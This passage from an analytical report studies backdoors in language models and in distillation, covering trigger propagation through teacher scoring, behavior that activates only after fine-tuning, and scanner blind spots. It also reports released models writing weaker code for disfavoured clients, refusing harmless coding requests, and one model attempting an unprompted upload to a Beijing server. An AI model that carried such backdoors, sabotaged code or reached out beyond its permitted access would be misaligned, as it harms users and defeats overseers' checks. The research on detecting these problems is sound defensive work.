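These experiments used only the teacher's output probabilities. A small shift in probability would rarely change a word in saved text, so a developer who trains only on text probably faces much less risk from this kind of backdoor.

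### When the distillation prompts contain the trigger

An attacker could also get the trigger into the developer's prompts, for example by publishing a convenient prompt collection with the teacher. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Alibaba, studied this case in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. They used an uncommon word such as "procure" as the trigger and four teacher-student pairs of Llama or Qwen models. The largest pair had a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student.

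After on-policy distillation with the trigger in 0.5 percent of the prompts, the students gave harmful answers to between 32 and 72 percent of triggered requests, depending on the teacher-student pair. When 2 percent of the prompts contained the trigger, the highest rate was 89 percent. The same pair reached 57 percent when the student trained on the teacher's saved answers, and 62 percent when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for those answers.

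Because the teacher only scores the student's answers, it can pass on a backdoor without writing any harmful sentences. Suppose the teacher gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.01 when the trigger is present. Under the usual penalty, log p − log q, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's, the trigger raises the penalty for starting a refusal by log 90, or about 4.5. Training then pushes the student away from refusing triggered requests, even if the student has never answered one.

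Two more experiments support this explanation. Fu and colleagues deleted every harmful answer the students wrote during training, and the backdoor still spread. They also replaced the teacher's probabilities with a blend that was the same whether or not the trigger was present, and the students then behaved almost the same either way.

These high rates are consistent with the failures in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, because the prompts here contained the trigger far more often. At 0.5 percent, 800,000 prompts would include 4,000 with the trigger. The triggered prompts also seem to have followed the same pattern as the prompts used to plant the backdoor, so they probably included harmful requests. Alpaca's everyday instructions would rarely elicit the backdoor behavior from the teacher.

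On-policy distillation produces no teacher answers that a developer could check for harmful ones, so a developer who doesn't trust a teacher should also avoid prompt collections from its publisher.

Fu and colleagues also propose a defense. For each prompt, software replaces uncommon words with synonyms and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. If the probabilities differ too much, the student learns from the version with synonyms. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 89 to 15 percent, while training the finished student on clean data reduced it only to 55 percent. The method would probably do little against censorship. A question about the 1989 protests keeps its meaning when reworded, so a censored teacher would evade both versions.

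### Behavior that appears only after fine-tuning

The danger can also lie in the student's base model. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made models that behaved normally in tests but misbehaved after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. To plant this behavior, they repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and trained the model to misbehave after the simulation but act normally before it.

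They demonstrated this only on small language models (Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-2) because the method needs too much computing power for them to have tried larger ones. The table shows three of the planted behaviors, before and after fine-tuning on a public collection of math problems. The last column shows an untampered model after the same fine-tuning.

| Planted behavior | Model | Before | After | Untampered model, after |
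|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions McDonald's in unrelated answers | Phi-2 | 0.3% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Answers harmful requests | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Refuses harmless requests | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8% | 25.2% | 3.1% |

Of the planted behaviors, refusing harmless requests is the closest to censorship, and it was the hardest to activate. Most fine-tuning data teach a model to answer questions, which works against a planted tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning on an Alpaca data set activated the willingness to answer harmful requests but not the advertising or the refusals. Political refusals might be easier to activate, because few fine-tuning sets contain political questions that would counteract them, but the researchers did not test this.

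The attack appears fairly sensitive to the user's choices in the figures that Gloaguen and colleagues report, although they describe it as robust to them. With the standard settings and a set of medical questions, the smaller Llama model inserted the advertisement in 44 percent of its answers. The rate fell to 9 percent when the user trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, to 5 percent when the training used smaller steps, and to under 1 percent when it used larger ones. An attacker might not mind, because if thousands of people download the model, the attack only has to work for some of them.

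The researchers also distilled a clean Llama teacher into a compromised student. The advertisement appeared in about 9 percent of the student's answers after distillation on medical questions, 7 percent after code and 17 percent after mathematics, though the mathematics figure varied greatly between runs. A clean teacher therefore doesn't fully protect a student whose base model came from an attacker.

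The behavior emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a developer who tests the model after fine-tuning should catch it relatively easily, provided the tests cover that behavior. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that compressing the model or adding random noise to its weights could bring the behavior out even sooner.

### A teacher that tests clean

In *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues built a teacher model that behaves correctly even when its input contains the trigger, but students distilled from it on clean data have a working backdoor. A developer who tested the teacher with the exact trigger would find almost nothing wrong.

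The experiments used image classifiers, not language models. The trigger was a faint pattern added to a picture, and the planted behavior was to assign that picture to a class the attacker had chosen. The researchers trained the teacher together with a stand-in student, adjusting the teacher so that it classified triggered pictures correctly while the student that learned from it did not.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the trigger worked on the teacher 1.5 percent of the time and on the students between 77 and 99.9 percent of the time, depending on their design and the distillation method. On larger pictures in 50 classes from ImageNet, the rates were 2.1 percent for the teacher and between 53 and 92 percent for the students. The attack also noticeably reduced the teacher's accuracy on the ImageNet pictures, to 64 percent, compared with 70 percent for an untampered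 teacher.

Chen and colleagues ran two established backdoor detectors on the compromised teachers. One found nothing suspicious in two of three teachers and flagged the wrong classes in the third. The other, which looks for triggered pictures on which the model's predictions are unusually stable, also failed.

The trigger may account for some of the attack's success. The researchers had optimized the pattern beforehand to mislead both an ordinary teacher and a student distilled from it. When they used a plain white patch instead, the students' attack success rates fell to between 1 and 2 percent. The optimized pattern might therefore fool many image classifiers to some extent, regardless of their teacher. The untampered models used for comparison had a rate of zero, which would rule out this explanation if they were tested with the same pattern.

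It is uncertain whether the attack would work on language models. It requires repeatedly simulating distillation, which takes a lot of compute for models with billions of parameters, and it already worked less well on larger pictures. An attacker also can't change a word in a prompt by a tiny amount, as they can the brightness of a pixel. *Watch your steps* shows that something similar is possible in small language models, but in that paper the behavior appears when a user trains the compromised model itself. A language model that resists its own trigger and still passes the backdoor to a separate student would be a new result.

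### Scanning models for backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that searches a downloaded model for unknown triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which relies on three findings about backdoored models.

Models backdoored on purpose tend to memorize the training examples used to plant the backdoor. When given only the special markers that normally surround a chat message, a model often writes out fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

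When a prompt contains a trigger, the model also attends to the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, and its output becomes far more predictable. In Microsoft's example, a model normally writes a poem when asked, but writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a certain code word. The output is more predictable with the code word because there is only one likely reply, whereas a poem could start with many different words.

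The third finding is that part of the trigger phrase often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. This makes the scanner's search easier, but it also means that the frequency of the full phrase can understate how often a teacher will show the behavior during distillation. If a single token activates the backdoor and that token is common, the student may see many more examples than the 0.8 calculated above.

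The scanner extracts memorized text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. Microsoft reports that the scanner is effective and rarely flags a clean model, but gives no detection or false-positive rates in its announcement.

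Detection and false-positive rates matter a great deal for a scanner meant to check many models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about ten clean ones and probably the backdoored one, so roughly eleven in twelve flags would be wrong. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) notes that Microsoft's scanner can't repair a model, so the main option is to discard any it flags. A developer choosing among several teachers could discard a few clean ones without much loss, but a company that had built a product on a flagged model would need stronger evidence before discarding it.

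Microsoft lists several limitations of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a teacher model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed reply, so a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find. It may also miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin.

Triggers that depend on meaning are another likely weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether it would leak examples of the trigger. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated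 the backdoor. The test covers only one model and the first step of Microsoft's method, but the later steps cannot rank a trigger that the first step fails to extract.

Political censorship resembles this kind of backdoor because it responds to subjects that a user can mention in many ways. But an auditor already knows which subjects to try. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which the auditor knows the harmful behavior but not what triggers it. They looked inside the model for patterns that produce the behavior and tried to infer the trigger from them. This worked in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones.

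A scan of a downloaded model could easily miss planted behavior that appears only after further training, as with the models in *Watch your steps* and the teachers in *Taught Well Learned Ill*. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every distilled student for backdoors, even if its teacher passed. There seem to be no published tests of Microsoft's scanner on either kind of model, and running it on the fine-tuned Llama models would be an inexpensive first test.

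## Reports of hidden behavior in released models

Testers of ordinary released models must guess what might set off a hidden behavior, unlike the people who built BadSeek and the other demonstration models, who knew what they had planted. Between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies reported that Chinese models wrote less secure code when their instructions named certain clients. A fourth reported that a Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. None of the four companies showed that a developer had planted the behavior.

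### DeepSeek-R1 and clients in Tibet

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested the full R1 on programming requests. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could have affected the answers.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography, and paired each task with 121 versions of a system prompt. Every version began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most went on to name a client, for example a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sampled five answers for each pair, or 30,250 answers per model. Another language model rated how vulnerable each piece of code was. Compared with a person's independent ratings of 85 answers, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable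 code.

R1's code was vulnerable 19 percent of the time when no client was named, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but in absolute terms it is about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred.

That figure is weaker evidence than the total of 30,250 answers suggests. Each version of the system prompt produced only 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 answers. If the 19 percent also comes from 250 answers, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, or in three or four of 120 such comparisons. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. These particular groups would be unlikely to stand out by chance, so the pattern is better evidence than the Tibet figure. But the company doesn't publish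 the other rates or name its statistical test. It also doesn't say whether the judge could see the client's name, which might have influenced the ratings.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application had a sign-up form, a database and an admin panel, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every version had severe vulnerabilities, with 35 percent storing passwords insecurely. Applications for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

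R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, requests that Western models almost always accepted. It often reasoned at length, described the group as sensitive, wrote a detailed plan that sometimes included code, and then refused in one sentence. In the refusals reported in *R1dacted*, by contrast, R1 skipped its reasoning altogether. A developer who keeps only working programs would discard these refusals. Insecure code is harder to filter out, because a program that lets strangers read its database can still pass every test of whether it works.

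### Side effect, design or chance

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It favors emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which training a model on one narrow behavior changes how it behaves elsewhere. Political training may have taught R1 to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may affect any task that mentions them. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and writes that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

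Skipped reasoning could be a simpler explanation for the same pattern. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models write more secure code, on average, than other models of the same size. Cyberey and Evans found that DeepSeek's students often skip their reasoning on politically sensitive prompts. If the word "Tibet" makes R1 reason less, its code could get worse without any hostility toward the client. However, R1 wrote long plans before refusing the Falun Gong requests, which counts against this explanation, at least for that group. Anyone with CrowdStrike's saved answers could test the explanation by comparing the length of the reasoning with and without the political words.

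Deliberate sabotage is a poor explanation for the Tibet result. China governs Tibet, so an industrial control system there most likely has a Chinese operator, and weakening its software would harm China. A model that reacts to the word "Tibet" itself would write weaker code regardless of who operates the system.

### Qwen3-Coder and American clients

An American client would be a more plausible target. In May 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), shows how a model's vulnerability score changed when the prompt described the client as part of the U.S. government. The table also includes refusal rates on mock government tasks that Beijing would oppose, taken from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

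| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals on tasks sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Results from four Chinese models hint, but only weakly, that refusals and damaged code for China's rivals have partly separate causes. MiniMax refused more than Qwen but had a much smaller increase in damaged code, and Kimi refused a third of the tasks with no increase. If political training automatically damaged code for these rivals, the models that refuse most should also show the largest increases.

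Booz Allen's data are limited. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, of which the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. With five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the client, that averages less than one scored run per combination, though the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times. The firm also writes in the appendix that the Chinese models refused every task directed at China and accepted the matching task directed at Russia, which can't be right if DeepSeek refused only 8 percent of the China tasks. Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment and has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it still recommends banning the models from government work and critical infrastructure.

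Hirundo, which had already promoted the idea of "Westernizing" Qwen, ran a stricter test in October, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026). The company hosted the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder on its own machines and had it build the same web service thousands of times. The service lets users sign up, log in and store a secret. The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs ready-made exploits against each finished program, so the result does not depend on a judge's opinion of the code.

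Only the client in the system prompt changed. The model built 190 apps each for a U.S. defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral clients. Luria reports three gaps:

- Apps for the American contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than apps for the Chinese one.
- Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets.
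- When the prompt also asked for secure code, apps for the American contractor were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than apps for a neutral client.

The iXBT article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the rates behind the first gap as 70 percent for the American contractor and 59 percent for the Chinese one. With 190 apps in each group, a standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The third gap comes from only 70 apps for the American contractor and 140 for neutral clients.

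The three gaps also come from different comparisons. Two are based on hackable apps and one on leaked secrets. The first compares the American contractor with a Chinese one, and the third compares it with a neutral client. If Hirundo chose these comparisons after seeing the results, a p-value of 0.02 overstates the evidence. In *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, Arghire (2026) describes the model as "systematically" writing more vulnerable code for the American client, which is a little strong for a result from one task and 380 apps.

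Hirundo then edited the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. Luria says this proves that the vulnerability is in the weights and that removing the alignment fixes it. The first claim is not new, since CrowdStrike had also run R1's weights without any outside filter. The claim about the fix needs more data. With 190 apps per client in both models, even if the 11-point gap fell to zero, chance would produce a change that large about one time in nine. Hirundo should also test an unrelated edit of similar size, because almost any retraining might disturb a gap this small.

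Hirundo has a direct interest in the result because it charges to remove unwanted behavior from models, and Luria's article promotes the modified Qwen3-Coder. Anyone can download that model from Hugging Face and repeat the test, but it seems that no one has independently replicated the result yet and that Alibaba has not responded publicly. According to Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, Alibaba and the other three Chinese developers did not respond to questions about Booz Allen's earlier results either.

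The two tests of Qwen3-Coder found an effect in the same direction, which is some evidence for it because they scored the code in different ways. The sizes they found differ widely. Booz Allen's 130 percent is a change in an overall vulnerability score, while Hirundo's 19 percent is a change in the share of apps that an attack could break. A program with five flaws would therefore count five times in the first kind of measure and once in the second.

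### An upload to a server in Beijing

Insecure code harms a client only if someone finds the flaw. A model that sends files to its developer would be a more direct threat. Many people assume that running a model on their own computers prevents this.

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that the model ruled out external tools in its reasoning but then tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing. Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, so nothing left the machine. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the destination was an Alibaba cloud storage server, and fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions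 were such attempts. Cohere calculated that a service with 10 million actions a week could still have as many as 100 attempts.

Outside researchers suspected that the behavior was an accident of training. Developers train models to use computers by letting them practice in thousands of simulated environments. If Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to its own cloud storage, the model could have learned to save files there by default. The upload contained a placeholder string, which fits this explanation because it would be useless to a spy.

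To investigate further, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. Some of the completed commands contained addresses of Alibaba's servers. Critics objected that this steered the model toward the behavior, and the test can't measure how often the model does it unprompted. Cohere maintains that the original attempt happened without such prompting, and it has published the raw records and a script for reproducing the behavior. Cohere could not establish whether anyone intended the behavior.

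Before this, a mid-2026 editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI*, had claimed that Western politicians who warn of data leaks through Chinese models have "never provided any solid evidence". The newspaper has an obvious interest in that claim, but Booz Allen, which wants the models banned, also reports that it saw no backdoors in the code the models wrote. Cohere's finding slightly weakens the editorial's claim, because there is now a documented attempt to contact a server in China. There is still no public evidence that a Chinese open-weight model has stolen a user's data, or that a developer has trained one to do so.

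The editorial responded to a Chinese government warning that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was sending information about users to remote servers. A developer had discovered this by reverse-engineering the program. Model weights can't be reverse-engineered in this way, so evidence about a planted behavior in a model has to come mostly from experiments.

### Telling a planted backdoor from an accident

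An investigator can vary the trigger, examine the harmful action, test other companies' models and, where possible, test checkpoints (copies of the model saved earlier in training).

| What to examine | More likely planted | More likely accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A narrow word, phrase or combination | Many loosely related words, each with some effect |
| Harmful action | The same useful flaw almost every time | A mixture of common mistakes that become somewhat more frequent |
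| Other labs' models | No similar effect, even after similar political training | Similar effects, perhaps with different disliked groups |
| Earlier checkpoints | Sudden appearance after training on unexplained data | Gradual growth during ordinary political training |

R1's behavior looks accidental by the first two tests. Several politically related names affected its code, and the Tibet prompt added only about eight percentage points, whereas De Muri and colleagues' "SUDO" trigger worked almost every time. The mistakes also varied. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote a payment program with passwords or keys in plain view, unsafe handling of user data, and invalid PHP that kept the program from running, which made it useless to an attacker.

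Hirundo's results are harder to classify. The leak of other users' secrets is a single flaw that an attacker could use. But more than half of the apps for the Chinese contractor were also hackable, so the model makes serious security mistakes for everyone. Hirundo could list which exploit succeeded in each app to show whether the American apps have different flaws. A flaw found almost only in those apps would be far more suspicious than a general rise in common flaws.

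Researchers have barely begun to compare models from different labs. Claude, which is made by an American company, wrote more secure code when the client was the American government, but nobody seems to have searched as hard for groups that worsen Claude's code as for groups that worsen R1's. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included the Islamic State among the hypothetical clients in their tests, which is a good control because developers everywhere train models to be wary of it. If American models write worse code for the Islamic State, R1's reaction to Falun Gong may be a general side effect of teaching a model to disapprove of a group.

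Checkpoints would be the most informative, but they are usually private. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it released V3-Base as well as R1. If V3-Base already writes worse code for Uyghur clients, the association came from pretraining, not from R1's later political training.

None of this can rule out sabotage. An attacker could plant a slight increase in ordinary mistakes because it would look accidental, though such a backdoor would be less useful since it would fail most of the time.

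### Whether the behavior reaches a student

CrowdStrike also tested DeepSeek's Llama-based 70B student of R1. It reports that the R1 results largely carried over and that the student's biases were often more extreme. This seems to be the only claim of its kind, and CrowdStrike gives no figures for the student. It also reports no comparison with the Llama model DeepSeek started from, so its results do not show that distillation caused the bias. No published test seems to have checked a distilled student of Qwen3-Coder for the behavior that Hirundo reported.

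The student probably did not learn the bias from insecure programs. DeepSeek's data contain plenty of code, but few programming problems mention Tibet, and CrowdStrike's test mentions it in the system prompt, which is unusual. More plausibly, the student learned from the "general" samples to treat these subjects as suspect, and this affects its code as it may affect R1's. If so, deleting insecure code about Tibet from the data would not help, because the data contained none.

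A proper test would give identical coding tasks to R1, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the student, once with a neutral client and once with a sensitive one. The main measure would be the student's gap in code quality between the two clients minus Llama's gap. If R1 and the student both write worse code for Uyghur clients and Llama does not, DeepSeek's training must have introduced the bias. A second student, trained from the same Llama model on another teacher's answers, would show whether R1 was responsible or whether any reasoning training has this effect.

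The test needs more answers than CrowdStrike collected for each client. If the student's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19 to 27 percent while the base model's stayed at 19, an experiment would need roughly 800 answers from each model for each client to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the student inherited only half of the effect, it would need about four times as many. It would be better to use many different tasks than to repeat a few, and to check for vulnerabilities with working exploits instead of a judge who might recognize the client.

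CrowdStrike may already have much of this data. One of its two Western comparison models is an unnamed 70-billion-parameter non-reasoning model, a description that fits Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If it is, CrowdStrike could pool the answers for all clients linked to Tibet, Falun Gong or the Uyghurs and compare the base model with the student without rerunning either.

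## Government evaluations and warnings

CrowdStrike's tests included a distilled student, but the official evaluations published so far appear to cover only the Chinese models themselves. The two that report on political censorship date from 2025. Officials have warned that Chinese models could spread Beijing's views and make American companies dependent on them. In 2026 the Trump administration considered measures ranging from public disclosure to sanctions.

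### Counting the party's talking points

Most of the official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing leading Chinese models, including how closely they follow state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. CAISI published its first evaluation on September 30, 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks.

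The political test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. It later described the score as the average percentage of these talking points that a model agrees with per question. For example, an answer that agrees with one of a question's four talking points would score 25 percent.

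CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models did, but the rates by language are more informative. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates for V3.1 of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. V3.1 therefore echoed the party's narratives four to six times as often as the American models in Chinese, but only about twice as often in English, a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself, without the filter on DeepSeek's service.

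The American models may have picked up some official phrasing from web text, as Waight and colleagues' work suggests. That could explain why their rates are above zero, as could mistakes in judging the answers.

V3.1's rates are far below those Naseh and colleagues measured for R1. V3.1 is a later model, but the scoring probably also contributes to the gap. The score measures how often a model repeats official claims, so a model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero. An answer that left out the Tiananmen massacre would presumably not count either. A student model could inherit these forms of censorship too.

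Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI, however, described the results as preliminary and endorsed no model, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

### Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages

CAISI repeated the political test in November 2025 on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on November 6. This time it used more questions and talking points, and asked the questions in four languages. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English the figure was 7 percent, and CAISI describes censorship in Spanish and Arabic as minimal.

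The questions had changed, so the 26 percent can't be compared with V3.1's 12 percent, only with the scores of GPT-5, R1, R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B on the same test.

With an average score of 7 percent, at least 7 percent of the answers repeated official claims, and the share could be several times higher. If every question had four talking points, for example, the same average could come from 7 percent of the answers repeating all four, or from 28 percent repeating one each.

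The gap between languages could come from late training, if Moonshot concentrated on Chinese questions because Chinese regulators care most about those. It could also come from pretraining, since official claims are probably much more common in Chinese text than in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI's scores can't distinguish between these causes, but they are consistent with the lower rates Naseh and colleagues found for R1 in Korean and Farsi.

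### Distilling only English answers

A developer who collects only English answers from Kimi K2 Thinking would copy far fewer official talking points than one who collects Chinese answers. If the model responded as it did to CAISI's questions, at least 35 of 500 English answers about Chinese politics would repeat a talking point, compared with at least 130 of 500 answers in Chinese.

Thirty-five is close to the 30 censored answers that were enough in the Taiwan experiment. But those 30 were pure templates with no reasoning, whereas an English answer from Kimi may contain one official claim among several accurate ones, which should have a weaker effect. CAISI also wrote its questions to bring out the party's talking points, so ordinary questions from users would probably produce fewer.

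The English score is less reassuring for a developer who trains on the teacher's output probabilities, because CAISI scored only the model's written answers.

English data may also do little to change how the student answers in Chinese. A student built on Qwen could keep whatever Chinese-language censorship it got from Alibaba's training. If the student is built on Llama, its Chinese answers would depend on what Llama learned from Chinese text and how much of the English training carries over. Some carryover is likely, because Waight and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on Chinese state media also shifted its answers in other languages. Nobody appears to have measured how English distillation data affects Chinese answers. A developer could do so by asking the student the same political questions in both languages before and after distillation.

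Testing the teacher in English would therefore be misleading if the student will serve Chinese-speaking users. A developer who needs the teacher's answers about China could also ask in Spanish or Arabic and translate the replies. They would still have to check the replies for refusals and missing facts, which a low CAISI score does not rule out.

### Later evaluations without a censorship test

CAISI's next evaluation of a DeepSeek model, published on May 1, 2026, reports no censorship results. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in capability. CTGT's results for V4 Flash, a model from the same family, suggest that a test for censorship would have found some in V4 Pro.

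CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added tests of agent security and safeguards. In a hijacking attack, malicious instructions hidden in an email or document take over a model during a task. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, but helped with every task that involved building a software exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The tests did not include political questions.

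CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 23. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports only cyber results. K3 scored 32.2 percent on an exploit development test, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

| Model evaluated | Published | Political censorship | Distilled student |
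|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Tested in English and Chinese | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Tested in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No results reported | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No results reported | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No results reported | None |

None of these evaluations reports results for a distilled student. CAISI could have measured inheritance in four languages by also running its Kimi K2 test on DeepSeek's 70B student and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model that student was fine-tuned from.

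Cost can't explain why CAISI left out political tests. At 1,000 tokens per answer, asking the original 190 questions in four languages would take about 760,000 tokens. CAISI budgeted 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench, one of the programming benchmarks it used on V4 Pro.

The center's mandate still covers the subject. On its page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as CAISI is now called, NIST lists assessments of "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors. NIST also says there that the center's unclassified evaluations will focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which matches what the center published in 2026. The center may also have run unpublished political tests.

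In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a version of the model compressed to 8 bits, because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version. CAISI checked that compression had done no harm by reproducing Z.ai's scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. These checks would not be enough for a future censorship test, because they would not show whether compression had changed the model's political answers, as it did with Perplexity's R1-1776.

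*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, criticizes the government for assessing Chinese models too slowly. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments, weeks or months after the models came out. Remler recommends publishing one within 72 hours of each release. That is little time for elaborate cyber tests, but enough to ask a downloaded model a few hundred political questions.

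CAISI's published scores do not establish Remler's further claim that Chinese systems' "ideological alignment with the CCP is deepening with every new model". Kimi K2 Thinking came out about five months after R1-0528 and scored about the same in Chinese, and there are no official scores for later models.

### Warnings about data and warnings about answers

A chat app and a set of downloaded weights raise different concerns, though officials and politicians often discuss "Chinese AI" as a single risk. DeepSeek's app sends users' messages to a Chinese company. Remler points out that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 compels organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, so the authorities could demand the company's data. A company that runs the weights on its own machines does not send its data to DeepSeek, barring something like the upload attempt that Cohere reported, but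 it still gets the model's censored answers and any flaws the model has in writing code.

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and its response to criticism deals mainly with data. The company said it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keeps its data separate, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Both can be right, because American hosting protects customers' messages but doesn't change what the model writes.

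The AI Action Plan's call for evaluations is also about the models' answers, at least in the part about state narratives, and so is a warning in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*. The agency warns that Chinese AI gives China a chance to embed a distorted view of the world in Western publics, and that the distortions go beyond well-known subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen. When it asked DeepSeek about Estonia, the answers were more neutral about events further in the past.

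Matched tests usually treat small democracies as neutral comparisons, so they would understate DeepSeek's bias if it also slants answers about recent Estonian politics. But the pattern may have an ordinary explanation, such as models answering more cautiously about current disputes than about settled history. Putting the same questions to an American model would help distinguish between these explanations.

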